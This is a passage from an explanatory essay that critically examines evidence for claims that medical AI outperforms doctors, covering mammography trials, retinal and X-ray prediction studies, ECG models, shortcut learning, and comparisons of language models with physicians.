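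Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on average. Among knees with the same radiologists' grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, which would suggest that most of it came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Among knees with the same AI score, the gap was 6.1 points. More than half of the gap in pain therefore remained, although *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes the AI as having eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment.

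The AI also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race. It seems to have found signs of painful damage that the grading scale, developed decades ago in white British populations, leaves out.

Pain is not a fair standard for comparing the AI with the radiologists. The team trained the AI to predict pain, while the radiologists graded visible damage on a conventional scale. They might have predicted pain better than their grades did if someone had asked them to.

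Pierson's team dealt with part of this problem. They converted each grade into the pain rating it best predicted, and the AI still did better when they reduced its score to five levels. The study is therefore good evidence that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade misses, but not that the AI is better than a radiologist at judging how much arthritis a knee has.

The radiologists' own later grades can be used to judge between them and the AI, and any bias in those grades should favor the radiologists. Among knees that started with the same grade, those with worse AI scores tended to have slightly worse grades later. But the AI's scale is finer, so it may just have picked out knees that were already close to the next grade.

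Response to treatment would be more informative. If surgeons used the AI's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would double, from 11% to 22%. The team did not test the AI's effect on treatment, so it is unknown whether those patients would benefit.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Breast screening offers a better way to judge between an AI and an expert panel. Some women develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer after a clear mammogram but before their next screening. These cases, called interval cancers, reveal missed cancers without anyone rereading the mammogram, although some are fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen at the time.

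*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest, with the AI marking suspicious areas on the riskier images. The trial therefore compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not, and did not test the AI alone.

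| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% reduction as established, which is too strong.

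The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret than it looks. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the group with AI support. Chance may account for some of these. Others may match cancers in the control group that doctors will diagnose later, in which case the AI helped radiologists find cancers early.

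The rest may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and a biopsy cannot rule it out, because the cells are cancerous. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would reduce the sensitivity with AI support to 76.9% and shrink its lead from nearly seven points to three.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, looked at what kinds of cancer the AI helped to find. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis, did not increase. Screening found 16 triple-negative cancers, which have a poor prognosis, in the AI group and 6 in the control group.

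However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The extra detections probably include both useful early diagnoses and some overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds would help show the proportions. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the women screened with AI support should have fewer cancers left to find.

For extra cases like these, *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* recommends that reviewers ask whether the patients found by a more sensitive test have the same kind of disease as those found by the old one, and whether their risk from the disease outweighs the harms of treatment. If not, a trial of treatment may be necessary.

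The trial also gives reason to doubt that the AI would have done as well alone. The AI gave 3,800 mammograms its highest risk score, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women from the whole group. They recalled only 38.9% of even the small share that it flagged as extra-high risk. An AI working alone could use a stricter cut-off, but the trial doesn't show how many cancers it would then miss. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists.

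### When the umpire leans

Doctors usually biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious to them. If the AI flags a tumour that the radiologists dismiss, there may be no tissue to show which was right. This was true in the Swedish trial, and it is a bigger problem when researchers run an AI on old scans.

Suppose the AI and the panel each find 40 cancers that the other misses. Doctors biopsy all 40 of the panel's cancers, but they confirm the AI's only if those cancers cause symptoms during follow-up. If 15 do, the panel appears to have found 40 extra cancers and the AI 15, and the AI's other 25 are counted as false alarms.

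Running the AI alongside radiologists does not necessarily solve this. In an earlier study that Hernström and colleagues describe, two radiologists met to review suspicious AI results and could still decide not to recall the woman. A fairer design would give further tests to a random sample of the patients whom only the AI flagged.

Treatment can also bias the outcome used to compare the AI with the panel. In the earlier example, the AI alone flagged 200 patients and the panel alone flagged another 200. If the two are equally good, the same number of patients in each group have the disease, say 100. Doctors who follow the panel treat only its patients. If treatment halves the death rate among those with the disease, about 24 of the AI's patients will die and 14 of the panel's, and the AI will look better only because its patients went untreated.

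*Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) describes a design that can avoid this, the "randomised discordance trial". Everyone has both tests, and investigators randomise and follow up the people whose results conflict. To compare an AI with a panel, they would randomly assign one of the two to guide each of these patients' treatment. If patients do better when doctors follow the AI, its advice is better in the way that matters most to them. Any harm from overdiagnosis by the AI would count against it.

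In one example, investigators using this design had to recruit just over a quarter as many people as they would have for a conventional trial. It would be hard to justify for a suspected cancer, though, because few doctors would choose at random whether to investigate what a panel believes is a tumour.

Some disagreements between an AI and an expert panel cannot be settled by independent evidence. *Methods for developing diagnostic criteria for conditions without objective tests* (White, Barker and colleagues) reviews how experts write criteria for conditions that have no biomarker or reference standard. Outcomes can show that one set of criteria predicts disability or response to treatment better than another. But if the criteria are all that defines the condition, no outcome can show that an AI is better than the experts at telling who has it. Similarly, no one can show that a conventional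 threshold, such as 125 micrometres for macular degeneration, is in the wrong place without first saying what the threshold is for.

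## What does it show when AI reads from an image something clinicians cannot see?

Some questions about an image have answers that don't depend on how clinicians read it. Hospital records give a patient's sex, and an ultrasound scan shows how well the heart pumps. If an AI predicts these from a photograph of the eye or an electrical tracing of the heart, researchers can score it against the record or the scan. The AI can score 100% even if a panel would have disagreed with it, and copying a panel's mistakes would not raise its score.

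Records also contain errors, but a clerk's mistake does not depend on what the eye looks like, so it favours neither the AI nor a clinician.

### Sex and age from the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. For quantities such as age, they reported the mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the true value, and compared it with the error from guessing the group's average for everyone.

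| | Network's error | Error from guessing the average | Variation the network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 3.26 | 7.06 | 74% |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 | 36% |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 13% |
| HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar (percentage points) | 1.39 | 1.67 | 9% |

The HbA1c figures come from EyePACS and the others from UK Biobank. The networks also distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, and current smokers from other people with an AUC of 0.71.

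Poplin and colleagues did not test whether doctors could make the same predictions, but Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, later tested 26 ophthalmologists. Each saw 100 pairs of retinal photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. AUC is the probability of ranking such a pair correctly, so 51.6% can be compared with Google's AUC of 0.97, although the photographs were different.

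Poplin and colleagues also predicted who would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years. Their network's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, and 0.66 for the patient's age alone. The test group had only 150 such events, so these figures are too imprecise to rank. The network can estimate age to within about three years, so much of its success here may come from recognising older patients.

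Other teams have confirmed the result for sex, usually with lower scores. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, reached an accuracy of 82.9% on UK Biobank photographs. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported an AUC of 0.93, but their network's accuracy was 78.6% at an outside clinic and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the centre of vision. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, studied a more varied group of patients and got an AUC of 0.80 for sex and an average error of 6.3 years for age.

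In August 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reported that a network could also predict sex in patients with retinas damaged by diabetes. The effect is real, but the 0.97 depends on having many photographs and the right type of patient.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. When the team trained a network on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. The team did not test radiologists on the task but wrote that experts generally do not believe it is possible.

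They then looked for an ordinary explanation. Perhaps the networks recognised body size, or diseases that are more common in one group. The team tried to predict race from these facts directly, without an image:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

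None of these is nearly as predictive as the X-ray. But when the team trained a network on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. That may be because balancing the groups left fewer X-rays to learn from, or because disease contributes more than the table suggests.

The team also altered the images to find out where the information was. Networks still had an AUC above 0.95 when the X-rays were only 160 pixels across, and did better than chance on a grid of four pixels by four. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When a filter removed the broad shapes and kept the fine texture, the networks could still predict race even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Using one ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as using the whole image.

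So the information is spread through the image rather than confined to one bone or organ. This rules out some explanations, such as a printed marker in the corner, but the source could still be a property of the body that affects the whole image, or the way a hospital takes or processes its X-rays.

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which used 1,296 X-rays, reached an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race (95% interval 0.54 to 0.79). Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way Jabbour's team reused a network trained on other collections may have hurt its performance.

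### Heart disease from an ordinary electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, but it does not measure how well the heart pumps. Doctors assess pumping with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram, which they use to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

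There is good reason to expect valve disease to affect an ECG. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that a narrowed or leaking valve overloads the heart, which changes the size of its chambers and the path of the electrical signal. Cardiologists already look for some of these changes on an ECG, but they miss many cases.

Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested an AI for low ejection fraction on more than 50,000 ECGs in 2019. According to *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, it had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Patients with a positive AI result but a normal echocardiogram counted as false alarms, yet they were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as patients with normal results on both tests. Some of those false alarms may have been early warnings, as raised troponin was in patients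 whom older tests had cleared.

The same group also trained an AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. It often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG may show a normal rhythm. The AI had to use these normal-looking ECGs to identify patients who had atrial fibrillation at another time. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5% in a study of more than 180,000 patients.

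These labels are less certain than a patient's sex, because someone with no recorded atrial fibrillation may have had it when nobody was recording. Performance also depends on which ECGs are used. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, found that it was especially high when they included ECGs taken after the arrhythmia had appeared. An AI might then be detecting what the arrhythmia, or the drugs for it, had done to the heart, which is useful for finding past episodes but does not predict the first one.

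Noseworthy and colleagues tested the AI on about 1,000 new patients at risk of stroke, who wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 people the AI had rated high-risk (7.6%) and 6 of the 370 rated low-risk (1.6%). The AI had clearly detected a real difference in risk, though more than nine in ten of the high-risk patients had no episode while they wore the monitor. The study also reported that AI-guided screening detected atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk group, compared with 3.6% under usual care. Much of that gain may be due to the monitors, since anyone who wears one for weeks is more likely to get a diagnosis.

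A newer model, EchoNext, is designed to detect several kinds of structural heart disease, including faulty valves and weak heart muscle. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (September 2026) reports that EchoNext's developers used more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients, and that the model had an AUC of 0.85. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a May 2026 review, reports that EchoNext outperformed cardiologists at this task.

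Some of these models have also performed well in other hospitals. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (September 2026) describes one for detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Its AUC was 0.96 in the original study and 0.92 in patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that an FDA-cleared model for detecting weak hearts was accurate in four American health systems, although differences in file formats can cause trouble.

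Three randomised trials have tested whether such an AI helps doctors find patients with a low ejection fraction. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled their results, covering 37,467 participants, in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Doctors who received the AI's results made 36% more new diagnoses (95% interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for about every 204 patients screened. In the two trials where doctors decided whom to scan, those with the AI's results did not order significantly more echocardiograms, so they seem to have chosen more suitable patients to scan. Even so, only 20% to 34% of patients scanned after a positive AI result had a low ejection fraction.

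Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "high" in their text and "low" in their table. The low rating is closer to correct, because doctors knew when they had the AI's help and the trials followed patients for different lengths of time. In the smallest trial, of pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, everyone in the AI group also had an echocardiogram at the start, which would probably have found extra cases even without the AI.

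The largest recent trial is more convincing. Tsai, Lin and colleagues randomised 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan (*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 2025). Among patients the AI rated high-risk, 29.3% saw a cardiologist when their doctors received an alert, compared with 23.5% when their doctors did not.

Trials have not yet shown a benefit to patients. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* concludes that they have shown earlier detection, but no reduction in deaths or hospital admissions for heart failure and no increase in patients starting the recommended drugs.

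### From a hidden sign to a better diagnosis

It is tempting to argue from these results like this:

1. The image contains information about the patient.
2. The AI extracts it.
3. Clinicians had not.
4. Therefore the AI is better than clinicians at diagnosis.

The fourth step doesn't follow, even if the other three are true. Ophthalmologists never learn to tell a patient's sex from the retina because the patient is sitting in front of them. Their score of 51.6% on a task nobody taught them is no evidence of how well they find disease, which they spend years learning to do.

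We also can't infer much about how well a network will predict one label from its success on another. Google's networks predicted sex almost perfectly but explained only 9% of the variation in HbA1c, a standard measure of diabetes control, even though most of those patients had diabetes.

When AI reads something from an image that clinicians cannot see, it at least shows that experts do not use all the information in the image, so even a good panel's performance is not the limit of what an AI could achieve with it. Finding out whether the unused information helps with a particular disease requires labels for that disease from outside the panel. The study that predicted knee pain from X-rays took this approach.

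The ECG results come closest to supporting the fourth step, because a weak heart is a disease and EchoNext's developers compared the model with cardiologists on the same question. But reading an ECG is only part of a cardiologist's work. A cardiologist who suspects a weak heart orders an echocardiogram, which is the test that supplied the AI's labels.

### Beer, beans and X-ray machines

The first step can also fail if the information in the image isn't about the patient's body. Hill, Koback and Schilling showed this in 2024 by training simple networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says these predictions have no medical basis.

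The networks had taken a shortcut, relying on something that correlates with the label in the data. A likely candidate is where the patient had the X-ray. In a related paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could name the clinic a knee X-ray came from with more than 95% accuracy. Clinics use different equipment, and people in different places eat differently.

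Modest differences between clinics are enough to produce such a result. Suppose two clinics have equal numbers of patients, and 30% of patients avoid beans at one and 60% at the other. A network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.65, slightly higher than the real network's AUC for beans, without using any information about the knee.

Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. It would presumably beat any radiologist at that, but that wouldn't make it a better diagnostician. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports the team's view that a claim to have discovered a new medical pattern needs much stronger proof than a correlation found by a network.

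The beer result could rest partly on real anatomy rather than artefacts, because men and women differ in both their knees and their drinking habits. Even so, it would not show that drinking beer changes the knee.

Shortcuts could also explain part of the result for race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites the settings used to take an X-ray, such as the view, as major contributors to race prediction. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the rays pass from back to front. If the patient is too ill to stand, the rays usually pass from front to back. In a hospital where patients of one racial group are more often too ill to stand, the view gives some information about race.

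Gichoya and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. Their networks still predicted race well when they used images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. They add that all patients in two of their collections had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". This is a good reply to the idea that the networks merely recognised the hospital. It is a weaker reply to the idea that they detected how each X-ray was taken, because staff can use one machine in several ways and choose the settings to suit the patient. Settings probably explain some of the performance, but it is not clear how much.

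In disease detection, an AI can take a shortcut by relying on signs of a diagnosis that clinicians have already made. *SHORTKIT-ML* (April 2026) lists networks that detected a collapsed lung by spotting the chest drain, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a network would score well on X-rays of treated patients but fail on those of untreated patients, who need the diagnosis.

Testing an AI model at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays got most of their performance from shortcuts, partly because developers had taken the images of infected and healthy patients from different collections. Some of these shortcuts also worked on outside data.

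Researchers can instead cover the part of the image that ought to matter. If a network still detects lung disease when the lungs are covered, it is using something other than the lungs. *Mask of Truth* (2025) did this and found strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores showed no sign of a problem, but other checks suggested that there could be hidden shortcuts. Heat maps, which highlight the areas that influence a network, were inconclusive too, because a network can use the wrong feature within the right area. *RoentMod* (March 2026) makes artificial changes to an X-ray to see which ones alter a network's answer.

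The evidence for the ECG models is stronger than for most. They have worked in several countries, and patients they flagged went on to have more disease. A model might still rely partly on signs of age or general ill health. That is acceptable for screening if the model finds the right patients, but it would not mean the AI had discovered a new sign of heart disease.

### Can people learn to see it?

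When Google announced that a network could tell a person's sex from an image of the retina, ophthalmologists were puzzled about how. Some of the guesses that Dieck and colleagues collected were anatomical, such as the thickness of the optic nerve, and another was that the network had detected traces of mascara.

Delavari and colleagues used a neural network to look for differences between men's and women's eyes that people could learn to see. They trained it on photographs of healthy eyes and studied what it responded to, using heat maps and images altered to look more male or more female. This gave them 14 possible differences, which they tested by measuring 100 new photographs. They confirmed nine, then retested those on another 400 photographs and confirmed five. Men tended to have more blood vessels in the upper outer quarter of the retina, a longer network of vessels with more branches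 and junctions, and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

The second round of testing was essential because men's optic discs looked clearly larger in the first, by 0.71 standard deviations, but in the second the difference was only 0.12 and could have been chance. The largest difference that held up in the second round, in the number of junctions, was only 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, someone who counted the junctions perfectly would choose the man's eye in about 58% of male-female pairs.

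The team then taught these differences to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People with no experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| The team's own network (AUC on two test sets) | | 0.66 and 0.73 |

After 15 minutes, people performed nearly as well as the network that had inspired the lesson. But that network was trained on only 3,306 photographs, and Google's, trained on about 1.8 million, performed far better. Everyone had both the lesson and practice with feedback, so we can't tell how much the newly found differences helped and how much people learned on their own from the feedback.

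Dieck and colleagues got less encouraging results from an online quiz. They taught about 200 people to look at the angle between certain blood vessels, gave them 50 practice images with feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. The participants averaged 54%, and pooling their answers raised that to 58%. The best participant scored about 70%, compared with the network's 82.9%. Ophthalmologists again did no better than anyone else.

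Careful measurement of retinal photographs can identify a person's sex better than clinicians can by eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier formula from the same team that combined the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the blood vessels, and had an AUC of 0.78. Delavari and colleagues caution that this work tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

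"Cannot see" therefore covers at least two things. Some of what the network used was visible, but people missed it because nobody had told them where to look. Delavari and colleagues compare this with telling the sex of day-old chicks, which people thought took years to learn. Biederman and Shiffrar found that beginners could match professionals after being taught a simple feature to look for.

The rest may consist of many faint differences that no one can weigh up by eye, or of features that researchers haven't identified yet. Neither experiment shows how well people could learn the task, because both gave participants only a short lesson and a few dozen practice images. Radiologists and ophthalmologists learn their usual tasks from thousands of cases, so a fairer comparison would give them months of practice with the correct answers.

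## Which claims that AI outperforms doctors survive these tests?

Most of the well-known claims survive only as claims that AI outperforms individual doctors. For each one, we need to know who or what set the correct answers, whether the doctors in the comparison helped to set them, whether the judges knew which responses came from the AI, and how closely the doctors' conditions in the study resembled their normal work.

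| AI and task | What set the right answers | Whom the AI was compared with | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mammogram reader (2020) | Biopsy and follow-up | Radiologists' original decisions in the clinic | Better than single readers, about level with two readers together |
| GPT-5 on exam questions (2025) | The exam's answer key | People not yet licensed to practise | Neither better than practising doctors nor better than a panel |
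| Microsoft's diagnostic system (2025–26) | The diagnosis published with each case | Generalists working alone | Better than individual generalists in a simulation |
| OpenAI's o1 on emergency patients (2026) | Two doctors who read the full record | Two other doctors working from the same text | Better than each doctor early on, about level with one of them by admission |
| GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional (2026) | Criteria written by physicians | Replies written by physicians | Better at meeting the criteria, unknown whether better for patients |

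None of these shows that an AI is better than an expert panel. The clearest evidence for that is still the chest X-ray study by Huh and colleagues.

Researchers have long made strong claims from weak comparisons. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran et al., 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. The abstracts of 61 stated that the AI did at least as well as the clinicians, but only nine studies were prospective and only six took place in a real clinical setting. The median comparison group had four experts, the same number as CheXNet's. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias.

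### Mammograms checked by biopsy

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) used a much better reference standard than most studies. The researchers ran Google's AI on old mammograms from about 26,000 British and 3,000 American women. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it during a follow-up period long enough to include her next screening.

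The study compared the AI with the radiologists who had read the mammograms in the clinic. Those radiologists had access to the women's histories and earlier images, while the AI had only the latest mammogram. The AI's false positive rate was still 5.7 percentage points lower than the American radiologists' rate, and its false negative rate was 9.4 points lower. Compared with the first of the two radiologists who read each British mammogram, the AI's rates were 1.2 and 2.7 points lower.

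British screening combines the opinions of two readers. The AI was only "non-inferior" to their joint decision, meaning that it was no more than five points worse. So the study supports the claim that the AI was better than single readers, but not that it was better than even a two-person panel.

The reference standard probably leaned towards the radiologists, since women whom they recalled were more likely to have a biopsy.

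### GPT-5 and the answer key

In August 2025, Wang, Hu and colleagues reported "above human-expert performance" in *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*. On difficult exam questions that combined text with images, GPT-5 outscored "pre-licensed human experts" by 24 percentage points on reasoning and 29 on understanding.

People who haven't yet obtained a licence are a poor choice of expert. The claim is also about multiple-choice questions, where someone has already gathered the relevant facts and listed the possible answers. An exam's answer key has the same limitation as a consensus label. Higher scores on the same questions, which newer models would no doubt achieve, still wouldn't show how AI compares with practising doctors.

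### Microsoft's five simulated doctors

Microsoft's system has to gather the facts for itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests. Another AI model, the "gatekeeper", releases each finding only on request. The reference standard is the diagnosis published with the case, which none of the competing doctors helped set.

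The system makes one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one monitors the cost and one checks the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders. The five-doctor version identified the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

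King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's AI correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and got 20% right, but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. In a new version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the physicians could consult reference materials. They got 36% right and the AI got 83%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

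The AI's advantage fell from more than fourfold to a little over twofold, almost entirely because the doctors' score rose. The two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways, but the second comparison is much fairer because doctors ordinarily look things up in their work.

A gap of 47 points is still large, but it applies to cases that Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) calls "highly unusual and confusing". A hospital would normally bring in specialists for such patients, whereas the doctors in the study were generalists working alone. The cases also include few patients with nothing much wrong, so a system that was too quick to suspect rare diseases would lose few points.

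EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system also scored 80% on a set of emergency department cases separate from the journal's puzzles. Microsoft plans a study at an American medical centre in which patients will interact with the system.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The most careful of these comparisons first appeared as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The main results had hardly changed when Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, but they shortened the title to *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* and removed the word "superhuman" from the abstract.

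The paper contains six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which date from 2024. The most important one used real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The preprint describes the procedure:

1. The team randomly selected 80 patients who had come to the emergency room during a two-week period and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The *Science* paper analyses 76 of them.
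2. Two senior internists on the team independently read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. They settled any differences in person.
3. The team gave o1, an older model called GPT-4o and two other internists the text recorded at triage, after the emergency physician's examination, and on admission. At each stage, they listed up to five possible diagnoses.
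4. Software put all the lists into the same format. The two internists who had set the final diagnoses then scored each list from 0 to 5 without being told who had written it.

A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
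| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This design avoids most of the problems that undermine other studies. The competing doctors did not help set the diagnoses. The two internists who set them could use test results and events from after admission, so o1 could get credit for a diagnosis that nobody had suspected at triage. They also scored every list blind, unlike the reviewers in the embolism and urgent-care studies.

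The blinding was good but not perfect. One scorer correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written 15.2% of the lists, answered "can't tell" for 83.6%, and guessed wrong for only about 1%, so this scorer's guesses were nearly always right. The other scorer answered "can't tell" for 94.4%. Bias on the recognisable lists could have inflated o1's lead, but there were probably too few of these lists to explain all of it. The scorers initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, which adds noise but doesn't obviously favour either side.

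The larger problem is that the doctors were not doing their normal work. They never saw the patients, and each had to write more than 200 lists from notes. Emergency physicians also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and where each patient should go, which the experiment did not test. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

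The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, when o1 was right about only two more patients than the first doctor. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science*, allenlimd concludes that the AI's advantage shrinks as information accumulates.

The scores may also have been closer at the admission stage because the text by then included the treating doctors' own assessment and plan. Anyone who read it could adopt their diagnosis, which would narrow the gap whether or not o1 was worse at handling a fuller record. Still, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told NPR that o1 would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

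Nobody tested the two doctors together. At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, the first doctor about 42 and the second about 38. If the second doctor was right about at least nine of the 34 patients whom the first got wrong, their combined lists would have been right about at least as many patients as o1's. A combined list could contain ten diagnoses, so a fair test would require the pair to agree on five. The pair might well have matched o1, and a larger panel might have beaten it.

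The experiment therefore supports the claim that o1 was better than two individual doctors at suggesting diagnoses from early notes. Two doctors from one hospital can't represent the profession, though, and all the patients were ill enough to be admitted. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Rodman similarly claims only that the models' diagnostic ability isn't just an artefact of tidy test cases.

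The o1 models are now two years old. Thomas Buckley, another co-author, calls them "ancient history" in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*. Today's models would very probably do better on the same 76 patients. The team plans clinical trials, which could show whether better performance helps patients.

### 89% against 34%

The paper's most striking numbers come from five written cases about managing a patient's care. Doctors had taken the same test in an earlier study, which scored answers using a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) developed with 25 physician experts.

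| | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 34% |

After allowing for differences between cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that o1-preview scored 48 points higher than doctors using conventional resources (95% interval 38 to 59).

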